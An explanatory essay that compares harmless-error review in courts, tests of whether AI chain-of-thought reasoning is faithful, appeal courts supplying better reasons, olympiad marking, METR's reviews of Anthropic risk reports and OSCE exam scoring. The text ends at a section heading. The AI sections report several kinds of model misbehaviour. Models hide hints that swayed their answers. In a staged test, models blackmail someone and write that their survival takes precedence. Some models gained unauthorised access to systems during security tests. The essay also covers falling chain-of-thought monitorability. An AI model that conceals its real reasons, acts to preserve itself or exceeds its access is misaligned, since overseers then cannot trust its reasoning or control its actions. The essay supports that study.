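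But an exoneration doesn't prove that the trial error caused the conviction. James Tillman spent 16 years in prison in Connecticut after a rape victim mistakenly identified him. The state's supreme court ruled that any fault in the judge's instructions to the jury would not have changed the result. DNA evidence later proved Tillman innocent. Wetmore writes that it also proved the court wrong, but the jury might well have believed the victim even with perfect instructions. If so, the error was harmless under the effect-on-the-verdict reading, even though the jury convicted an innocent man.

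Whether defendants were actually innocent is a fair test of the guilt-based reading, because judges who use that reading are making a claim about guilt. But a court using the effect-on-the-verdict reading could correctly judge whether each error influenced the verdict and still uphold the convictions of many innocent people, so innocence is a poor test of that reading.

People exonerated by DNA are also an unusual group, because DNA can identify an attacker only if the attacker left biological material, somebody kept it, and the prisoner later managed to get it tested. This happens mostly in rape and murder cases. Eyewitnesses had identified the wrong person in 79% of the 200 cases, and the proportion may be very different for fraud or drug offences.

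Courts make thousands of harmless-error rulings every year, and we know of about 40 exonerees who received one. The biggest gap in the evidence is how many of the other defendants were guilty. Without that number, we can't work out how often such rulings uphold a wrongful conviction. The known cases do show that judges can be confident that the evidence of guilt is "overwhelming" and be wrong. This happened in 8% of the cases in one of Garrett's counts.

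### How well judges predict juries

To decide whether an error changed a verdict, a judge has to guess what a jury would have done without it. Barry Edwards argues that judges are bad at this, and cites a classic study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel that covered more than 3,500 criminal trials. The trial judges said how they would have decided each case, and the researchers compared their answers with the juries' verdicts. These are the results, leaving out trials in which the jury couldn't agree:

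| | Jury convicted | Jury acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have convicted | 64% | 19% |
| Judge would have acquitted | 3% | 14% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the trials. When they disagreed, the judge usually favoured conviction. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found much the same in a later study, with 75% agreement.

Barry Edwards goes a little too far in treating the disagreements as failed predictions. The judges gave their own opinions about guilt, and a judge who would have convicted might still have expected the jury to acquit. The figures are better evidence about the guilt-based reading. Appeal judges who ask whether they would convict, and assume that a jury would do the same, will tend to overestimate the chance of a conviction.

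Appeal judges are also at a disadvantage to trial judges because they work from a written record and already know that the jury convicted. People tend to see a known result as more predictable than it was. Students in Baron and Hershey's experiment similarly thought worse of a surgeon's decision after reading that the patient had died. A guilty verdict can make the evidence look stronger, even when the error helped to produce that verdict.

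### Measuring the change in the verdict

Courts could reduce the guesswork by asking the jurors. Wetmore mentions a proposal for jurors to fill in a form after the verdict, while the trial is still fresh in their minds, saying how important each disputed piece of evidence was. But people don't always know what influenced them, and Barry Edwards expects that jurors would deny drawing improper conclusions or giving in to pressure from other jurors.

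An experiment doesn't depend on people's explanations of their own decisions. Researchers can show one group a summary of the trial with the error and another group the same summary without it, and compare the verdicts. Barry Edwards defines the effect on the defendant as

P(guilty verdict | actual trial) − P(guilty verdict | trial without the error).

An error is harmful if it raised the probability of conviction by more than *T*, the amount of harm the law allows. The probability of conviction with the error isn't 1, even though the jury convicted, because another jury might have acquitted on the same evidence. Courts have never given a number for *T*, and no experiment can determine one, because it depends on how much unfairness people will accept.

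The difference between individual jurors' votes isn't the same as the difference in verdicts. Suppose, for simplicity, that a jury of 12 convicts if at least eight members start out in favour of conviction, and otherwise acquits. If researchers know what share of potential jurors would vote guilty, they can work out the chance that a randomly chosen jury convicts:

| Potential jurors who would vote guilty | Chance of conviction |
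|---|---|
| 60% | 44% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 80% | 93% |
| 90% | 99.6% |

An error that persuades an extra 10% of potential jurors makes a much bigger difference in a close case than in a strong one. If the friend's statement raised support for convicting Sam from 80% to 90%, it would raise the chance of conviction by about 7 percentage points. So the strength of the other evidence matters when judges ask how an error affected the verdict. But they would be using that evidence to estimate how much the error changed the probability of conviction, not to decide whether Sam is guilty.

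Real juries are less predictable than this. Barry Edwards cites research suggesting that juries that start out split nine to three for conviction convict about 80% of the time. His *Measuring Fairness* combines surveys of potential jurors with a more realistic model of how jurors persuade one another, and he has released free software that does the calculations.

The burden of proof matters most when an estimate is uncertain. Suppose researchers find that an error raised the chance of conviction by 12 percentage points, with a plausible range from 2 to 22, and that the law tolerates an increase of up to 10. Neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. On a direct appeal, that would be the prosecution, because it couldn't show that the effect was small enough. If the error was the defence lawyer's, it would be the defendant, because the effect might have been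 below 10.

In an early test, reported in *An Empirical Method for Harmless Error* (2015), Winkelman and colleagues gave 489 mock jurors written versions of three real cases, with or without the errors. The results closely matched the judges' assessments. Barry Edwards reports that his method also consistently reproduced appeal courts' judgments in cases involving coerced confessions, incompetent defence lawyers, improper arguments by prosecutors and faulty jury instructions.

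Agreement with judges is an odd way to validate a method meant to improve on them. If judges predict juries badly, a good method should sometimes contradict them. The agreement is reassuring if the test cases were easy ones, in which judges were probably right, but then it is little evidence of how the method handles close cases. A better test would be to predict the verdicts of new trials before they happen. Even that would be difficult, because lawyers change their arguments, witnesses forget things, and nobody can put the same jurors through the same trial twice. An AI model, however, can attempt the same problem again with one step of its reasoning removed.

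## Testing whether an AI's stated reasoning produced its answer

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. People who oversee AI systems read these chains to look for mistakes and bad intentions, which works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, a researcher can stop a model partway through its reasoning, change a sentence and let it continue, hundreds of times if necessary.

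### Proofs and explanations

A proof is valid if every step follows from the ones before, however its author thought of it. An explanation, by contrast, claims to report a cause. When a model rejects a job applicant and writes that the applicant is overqualified, readers will assume that this is why. Even if the applicant is overqualified, the explanation is false if the applicant's name changed the decision. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Thought Branches* that chains of thought almost never mention this kind of bias.

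A model's stated reasoning can be a valid proof but a false explanation of how the model got its answer, or the reverse. A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s, and says so, accurately reports an invalid method. If it instead remembers the answer and then writes out a correct division, the proof is valid but isn't how the model got the answer.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* suggests treating a chain of thought as a tool, like a scratchpad for memory and planning, instead of as a story about the model's reasoning. A scratchpad can reveal a lot even if it leaves things out. But someone who wants to know why a model made a decision still needs to find out whether the stated reason had any effect. There are three main ways to test this:

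| Test | What changes | What stays the same | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or corruption | One step, and whatever the model writes after it | The question and the earlier steps | The step affected the answer | The model ignored the change or repaired it |
| Hint | A clue added to the question | The rest of the question | The hint probably had an effect, so faithful reasoning should mention it | There is no influence to disclose |
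| Resampling | The model writes the step again, many times | The question and the earlier steps | The original step mattered | The step didn't matter, or the model keeps writing it again |

### Deleting or corrupting a step

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested an Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains of thought for each question. The researchers cut each chain short after every sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. On algebra problems, the full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model's answer was usually fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

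They also put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of people own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of people own at least four. When they changed the 24% to 20%, the model clearly used the altered number, since it calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and it chose 4.67%.

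Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar but much larger test. They took correct answers from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, altered a step in the reasoning and produced 21,238 continuations from the altered versions. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. The model's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it relied most on its written reasoning on the questions it found hardest. The kinds of mistake differed between sets, which could explain part of the gap, but the effect of numerical mistakes alone also varied. They rarely led to wrong answers in school mathematics but did so 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic.

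If the answer stays the same, it is hard to tell whether the model ignored the altered step or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu had an AI judge sort the unchanged answers into these two groups. The share it classed as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded the judge's instructions.

Models trained to reason at length are good at recovering when their reasoning is altered. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine such models on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. They altered the reasoning in seven ways, which included adding a made-up mathematical fact and replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and then ran each altered chain eight times. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the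 eight runs. Some alterations more than tripled the length of the reasoning, which suggests that the models were doing extra work to recover. A model that recovers in this way may depend heavily on its written reasoning, like a pupil who notices a mistake in their working and crosses it out.

### Adding a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the clue. They also need to repeat the original question without the clue, because models sometimes change their answers by chance.

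*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints such as an expert's supposed opinion could sway models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic tested six kinds of hint, from a user's suggestion to an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long and thorough explanation isn't evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

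Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. How often the models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers they gave to the user, so someone who sees only the final answer will miss most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

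Young also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a problem for anyone checking the reasoning behind correct answers, because the model rarely acknowledged the hints most likely to produce a right answer for the wrong reason.

AI agents also pick up clues from emails, notes and other files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, planted signs of a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, in 5,000 prompts and gave them to 15 open models. They counted a model as disclosing a clue's influence only if its reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, since a model can mention a preference without saying that it acted on it. All 15 models disclosed the influence less often,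 by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the clue came from a file fetched by a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. Models also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as browsing history. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably increase disclosure.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short account in words has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. They applied other tests to chains that had failed the hint test, such as replacing the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the failed chains passed another test. This is a fair objection to calling all the reasoning in such a chain fake. But if a hint changed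 the answer, an explanation that omits it is seriously incomplete, even if the rest of the chain also had an effect.

Macar and colleagues studied how a hint influences a model's answer when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. They used 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion had pushed a model towards a wrong answer, and for each question they took one chain that didn't mention the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, added longer and longer pieces of the chain after it, and ran the model 100 times from each point. The wrong answer usually became more likely gradually, with no sudden jump at any one sentence. So a grader who checks such a chain step by step might find no single step that is clearly at fault.

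### Resampling from a step

Instead of writing a new step, researchers can let the model do it. They stop the model just before a step, run it many times from there, and compare the results with runs that start just after the step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's effect as

P(original answer | reasoning including the step) − P(original answer | reasoning before the step).

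Researchers ran small Qwen3 models 50 times from each point in their chains of reasoning to estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake in its work. One made no difference, but the other led it to find a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised its chance of reaching the correct answer from about 52% to 94%.

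In one model's ordinary reasoning chains, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. AI judges that read the text were bad at identifying these steps, and the best scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained specifically for the task did much better on chains that ended in wrong answers, but still did badly on those that ended in right ones. Even if an AI grader can tell whether a step is valid, it can't reliably tell from the text whether the step affected the answer.

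A step can also be essential yet have no measured effect. If a model always works out the same intermediate result, it will do so again in every run that starts before that step, so those runs will look the same as runs that keep the step. *Thought Anchors* (2025) deals with this by counting only the runs in which the new step means something different. Macar and colleagues go further and keep resampling until the idea no longer appears later in the chain.

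They applied this to a staged scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Four models had written sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were easy to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. A reader who took the stated motive as the reason for the decision would probably have misunderstood it. But the test only measured the effect of the written sentences, and a model could have the same motive without writing it down.

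### A hundred runs with the flaw and a hundred without

Suppose a model gets the right answer to a problem, but one of its steps uses an invalid shortcut. A researcher keeps the question, the model, its settings and all the earlier steps the same, then runs the model 100 times from the flawed step and 100 times from a corrected version. The model gets the right answer 90 times with the flaw and 72 times without it. (A shortcut can help in this way if the valid method is longer and gives the model more chances to slip.)

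The difference is 18 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.72 × 0.28/100) = 0.054.

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 7 to 29 points. It excludes zero, so the flaw contributed to the right answer. The answer would probably still have been right without the flaw, since the corrected version succeeds 72% of the time, with an interval from 63% to 81%. The two tests give different results here, much as the two readings of harmless error did in Sam's case.

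Other results would lead to different verdicts:

| Right with the flaw | Right with the correction | Difference (95% interval) | Did the flaw contribute? | Would the answer still be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 18 (7 to 29) | Yes | Probably |
| 90 | 15 | 75 (66 to 84) | Yes | Probably not |
| 90 | 88 | 2 (−7 to 11) | Unclear | Very probably |
| 40 | 88 | −48 (−60 to −36) | No, it made the right answer less likely | Very probably |

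Checking whether a particular piece of reasoning contributed to the answer is the better way to grade it. The other test is closer to outcome grading, because a model that is good at the problem will pass it however bad the original step was.

When the result is 90 against 88, the researcher can't rule out a contribution of up to 11 points, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 835 runs of each kind. Testing every step separately also produces false alarms. If a chain has 200 steps, none of which matters, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten steps will seem to matter. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting shifts over the whole chain instead.

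The correction could also affect the answer just because somebody else wrote it. Von Recum and colleagues found that even paraphrasing a model's reasoning made the model less accurate. A third set of runs, with the flawed step reworded but still flawed, would show how much of the difference comes from the editing.

### How far to trust the tests

Testing a model's reasoning with handwritten edits can make the reasoning look less important than it is, because the edits may be unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had little effect. Sentences with the same kinds of meaning that the model itself had produced at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

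A model might also notice the edit. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four open models detected such changes only slightly better than chance, even when warned. But *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some frontier models recognise inserted text and often return to their usual answer without mentioning the insertion. A tester could mistake this rejection of inserted text for a model ignoring its own reasoning.

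Editing a written step can also overstate how much the model relied on it. A model may work out an answer without using the step, but then follow the step when it reads an altered version. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) checked for this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* by comparing edits to the text with changes to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. On simple lookup puzzles, editing a step switched a small model's answer to the predicted one 88.2% of the time, while changing only the activations did so 76.9% of the time. Some of the gap may come from the activation method itself, since changing the activations for the original fact in the question worked only 83% of the time.

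Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) report the most discouraging evidence in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. They designed tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate calculations the model must have done, so they could label 3,066 reasoning chains from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. Most of the popular tests did little better than chance at telling them apart. The best scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best at judging single steps scored 0.59. Rerunning the model can still show that changing a step changes the answer, but that is much weaker evidence that the chain as a whole describes what the model did.

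Most of these experiments used open models, many of them small, because the companies that make the strongest models generally don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. The problem may be worse for newer systems. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought. OpenAI accepts that it needs methods that go beyond reading the chain.

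Even a perfect test of faithfulness wouldn't settle how to mark a bad step. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that a pelvic examination is safe for the pregnant patient with bleeding, but doesn't recommend one in its final advice, and reruns show that the statement had no effect on that advice. A doctor who reads the statement might still carry out the examination, so a grader should penalise it in any reasoning that people will rely on. Similarly, an olympiad proof fails if the rest of the written argument depends on a false step, even if the model would have reached the same answer without it.

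## When a reviewer may supply a better reason

A reviewer who finds a bad argument for a correct conclusion may know a better argument. Under US law, if a trial court reached the right judgment for the wrong reason, an appeal court can uphold the judgment for the right reason. But if a government agency made the same mistake, the court normally has to send the decision back to the agency.

### Right judgment, wrong reason

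The usual authority for the first rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937). Gowran received a dividend of preferred shares and sold them within the year. The government demanded tax on the dividend, and the Board of Tax Appeals agreed. An appeal court then held that Congress had exempted dividends of this kind. But the government had also argued on appeal that Gowran had paid nothing for the shares, so everything he received from the sale was income. The Supreme Court accepted this argument and held that Gowran owed the tax.

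The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the rule in a 1940 tax case, holding that appeal courts must uphold a correct decision even if the lower tribunal gave a wrong reason. Florida's version is called the "tipsy coachman" rule, after an Oliver Goldsmith poem in which the coachman is drunk but the carriage still gets home. The trial record has to support the appeal court's new reason.

The main argument for the rule is that sending the case back to the trial court would be wasteful, because that court would only enter the same judgment again with a better explanation.

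A party that hasn't appealed can use a new reason to defend the decision it won, but not to gain more than that decision gave it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Helvering v. Pfeiffer* (1937), the government wanted to use its argument from *Gowran* to tax another $200,000. The tax board had ruled that this money wasn't taxable, and the government hadn't appealed that ruling, so the Court refused to consider the argument.

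Courts are also reluctant to overturn a decision for a new reason. In a 1935 ruling quoted by the case-law site Go Syfert, the Supreme Court reversed an appeal court that had decided against a taxpayer on a ground the tax board never considered. It reasoned that taxpayers are entitled to know "with fair certainty" the basis of the claim against them.

### Agencies have to give the right reason

The rule for agencies comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company because it thought earlier court decisions about managers' duties required it to refuse. The Supreme Court held that those decisions didn't require this. The SEC's lawyers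 argued that the agency's experience also justified the refusal, but the SEC hadn't relied on its experience in its decision, so the Court sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same result, relying on its experience and legal powers, and the Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

The Court applied the *Chenery* rule again in 2023. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, had banned the Michigan bank executive Harry Calcutt from the industry for life and fined him $125,000. According to the law firm Dorsey, a federal appeal court found two legal errors in the FDIC's decision but reviewed the record itself and decided the evidence still supported the penalties. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) reversed the ruling without hearing oral argument. It called the rule "simple but fundamental" and told the appeal court to send the case back to the FDIC.

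There are narrow exceptions. Notice & Comment's *Chenery in the Trenches* quotes the Supreme Court as saying that a court need not send a case back to the agency if there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about what the agency would do. Midpage's *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) lists a related exception for cases in which the law required the agency to take a particular action. The appeal court had thought that sending the case back to the FDIC would be a useless formality, but neither exception applied, because the FDIC could have chosen a lighter penalty or none.

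An agency also can't defend a decision with reasons it thinks of later. In 2020 the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to end a programme that shielded from deportation people who had been brought to the United States as children. The Court refused to consider new reasons that officials had given nine months after the decision. To rely on those reasons, the government would have had to make a new decision.

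### Why the rules differ

Suppose a judge dismisses a lawsuit because it was filed too late, but has miscounted the days. The defendant had also argued that the plaintiff already lost the same claim in an earlier case. If the record proves this, the law requires dismissal anyway, and an appeal court can uphold the dismissal for that reason.

Suppose an agency miscounts the days and refuses a factory a permit for applying too late. In court, the agency's lawyers defend the refusal by citing the factory's poor safety record. That might be a good reason to refuse, but the agency could also have granted the permit with conditions. Congress gave that choice to the agency, so neither the judges nor the lawyers can make it. The factory also never had a chance to show that it had fixed the problems.

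A reviewer has the strongest case for supplying a reason when the question has one right answer, the reviewer has the authority to give it, and the people affected have had a chance to respond. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court compared an agency's discretion to a jury's power to find facts. Appeal judges can't uphold a judgment by deciding a fact that only a jury may decide.

The agency rule can be slow and expensive. The SEC had to issue a second decision and return to the Supreme Court to reach the same result. But if courts routinely supplied better reasons, agencies would have less need to find good ones themselves.

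### Gaps a marker can patch

Olympiad markers have to decide how much of an argument they can supply for a contestant. For the 2019 USEMO problem about polynomials, Chen gives a deduction of 1 point for a minor error and 2 for a more significant one that is still easy to fix. The most common minor error was to assume that dividing one polynomial with whole-number coefficients by another gives a result with whole-number coefficients, when they could be fractions. Markers took off only 1 point because the solution "can be easily patched once this is pointed out".

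The deduction for leaving out a justification depends on how hard the justification is to supply. In the 2019 geometry problem, contestants who left out the crucial justification lost 3 points. In the 2021 divisor problem, one solution uses the fact that 2ʳ + 1 is a square only when *r* = 3. Contestants who stated this without proof lost 1 point, and those who cited a known theorem that covers it lost nothing. The proof is short. If 2ʳ + 1 = *k*², then 2ʳ = (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1), so *k* − 1 and *k* + 1 are both powers of 2, and the only powers of 2 that differ by 2 are 2 and 4.

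Markers want to know whether the contestant could have filled the gap, but the exam is over, so they have to guess. They know only whether they could fill it themselves, and an expert can fill many gaps that the contestant couldn't.

An expert may even repair an argument without noticing. Suppose a contestant writes that *n*² is divisible by 6, so *n* must be divisible by 6. The inference is valid because 6 is a product of two different primes, and a mathematician might accept it without stopping. But the contestant may believe that the same inference works for every divisor. It fails for 12, since 6² = 36 is divisible by 12 and 6 isn't. The script doesn't show whether the contestant knew the reason or was lucky, and a marker who supplies the reason automatically won't think to ask which.

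Chen advises problem captains to list in advance the claims contestants might guess without proving and the steps they are likely to leave out. Markers with such a list have to look for each justification on the page. They could catch some of the gaps the list misses by writing down everything they had to add as they read.

A reviewer who finds a gap in an AI model's proof doesn't have to guess whether the model could fill it, because they can ask. A good answer shows that the model can justify the step, but not that it had a justification when it wrote the proof.

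### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies publish risk reports to argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

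METR (2026) thought the survey was poor evidence about risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR acted like an appeal court that upholds a judgment for a different reason. But Anthropic couldn't have used the later evidence when it released the model, so it doesn't show that the release was well justified at the time. METR also wrote a second review covering changes Anthropic was expected to make to its report. It advised readers to use the first review, which judged the report as METR had received it.

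Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also covers misalignment, in which a model has goals or tendencies its developers don't want. Anthropic makes eight claims:

- The first is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- The next three are about alignment. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed.
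- Two more are about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.
- The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of anyone deliberately making a model misaligned.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

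Anthropic gave feedback on the review before publication. This led to minor edits but didn't change any of METR's conclusions.

Anthropic had already acknowledged some alignment problems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents support METR's doubts about alignment training. They are weaker evidence about safeguards, because the testers had turned off the safeguards against hacking.

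METR's reason in October was already part of Anthropic's argument, which also starts with what the models can't do. But METR gave the other claims much less weight, and this makes a big difference to what happens when capabilities rise.

Suppose two reviewers estimate the risk of a catastrophe by multiplying three probabilities: that a model is capable of causing one, that it would try if it could, and that the safeguards would fail to stop it. (The numbers are invented.)

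| | Capable | Would try | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A, current model | 50% | 1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer B, current model | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer A, fully capable model | 100% | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer B, fully capable model | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Reviewers A and B give the same estimate of the risk from the current model. If the next model is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe and nothing else changes, A's estimate doubles and B's rises a hundredfold. Even B's new estimate may be too low, because a more capable model might also be better at getting around the safeguards.

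Anthropic lists this kind of change among the limitations of its argument. Its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. It may therefore be hard to tell when limited capability stops being a good reason for confidence.

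A reviewer's reason also needs checking. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. This is difficult in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. As a result, readers can't fully test METR's reasons for its conclusions.

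### Three separate scores

A reviewer can keep these questions apart by scoring the result, the reason given and the best available reason separately:

| What to score | How to score it | Which decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Check it without relying on the argument | Whether to use this result |
| The reason given | Read what the author wrote and add nothing | How much credit the author gets, and whether to trust the author with similar work |
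| The best available reason | Find the strongest argument anyone has and list what it depends on | Whether to act on a result that nobody can check directly, and when to review it |

The statement in the 2019 geometry problem is true, so anyone can use it. A solution that doesn't justify the crucial step gets 4 points for the reasoning given, while the official solution would get 7. Only the 4 points should count towards the contestant's total.

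In METR's view, the reason given in the February risk report was inadequate, but the best available reason was good. The result should have no score, because nobody can directly check that a probability was low. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, since even a 10% risk would have led to no catastrophe nine times out of ten.

The reviewer should score the author's reason before supplying a better one, because gaps are harder to see once you know a good argument. They should then list everything they added and give the author a chance to respond. If the author only has to correct a calculation, that may be enough. But if METR's reason for thinking a model safe is that it is too weak to do much harm, Anthropic should decide again, on that basis, whether to use the model. It might approve the model's use but require a new decision before giving a more capable model the same access.

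## Checklists, overall judgments and what the scores predict

A doctor treating an emergency patient rarely writes out their reasoning, so an examiner has to infer it from what the doctor says and does. Many medical exams use an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, for this. Candidates move through a series of stations and spend a few minutes on a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient or carrying out a procedure on a model. An examiner watches and gives a score.

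Examiners score a station in two main ways. With a checklist, the examiner ticks off each listed action the candidate performs, and the ticks add up to a score. With an overall rating, which researchers call a global rating, an expert judges the quality of the whole performance, for example on a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent). Some rating forms have a single scale, and others have a scale for each of several broad qualities, such as communication and organisation.

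### Which scores are more consistent

Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with overall ratings in an exam where 53 trainee surgeons operated on models at eight stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then gave overall ratings, while the other gave only overall ratings. Reliability across the stations was 0.79 for checklist scores, 0.85 for overall ratings alone and 0.89 for overall ratings given after a checklist. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an exam marked with checklists would need about 12 stations, instead of eight, to reach 0.85.

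Overall ratings were also better at distinguishing junior trainees from senior ones. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the surgeons' level of training, and adding the same examiners' overall ratings raised this to 71%. The pattern was similar when Regehr and colleagues used the scores to predict independent judgments of the finished operations. Filling in a checklist first did not significantly improve the overall ratings.

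Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 45 studies that used both methods in simulations. Examiners agreed with each other about equally well with either method.

Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, got a much worse result for checklists. They filmed Dutch family-medicine residents (qualified doctors in specialty training) treating a simulated emergency patient, and had eight doctors from different specialties mark 22 of the films. The eight disagreed about which checklist items were relevant.

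| What the researchers measured | Checklist | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between stations, Regehr and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Consistency between stations, Ilgen and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Consistency between items on the form, Ilgen and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Agreement between examiners, Ilgen and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Agreement between examiners, Dankbaar and colleagues | 0.30 to 0.39 | 0.50 |

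The 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks, because an examiner who likes a candidate may give high marks for everything on the form. The items will then agree with each other even if the examiner's first impression was wrong. Consistency between stations is stronger evidence, because different examiners usually mark different stations.

Checklists and overall ratings often rank candidates similarly. Ilgen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.76 between them, so the two scores share about 58% of their variation. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, studied 93 Saudi medical students and found that the shared variation ranged from 35% to 87% across 20 stations. The average score at the station with the weakest match was 98%, so there was hardly any difference between students for the two methods to measure.

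### Why experienced doctors skip steps

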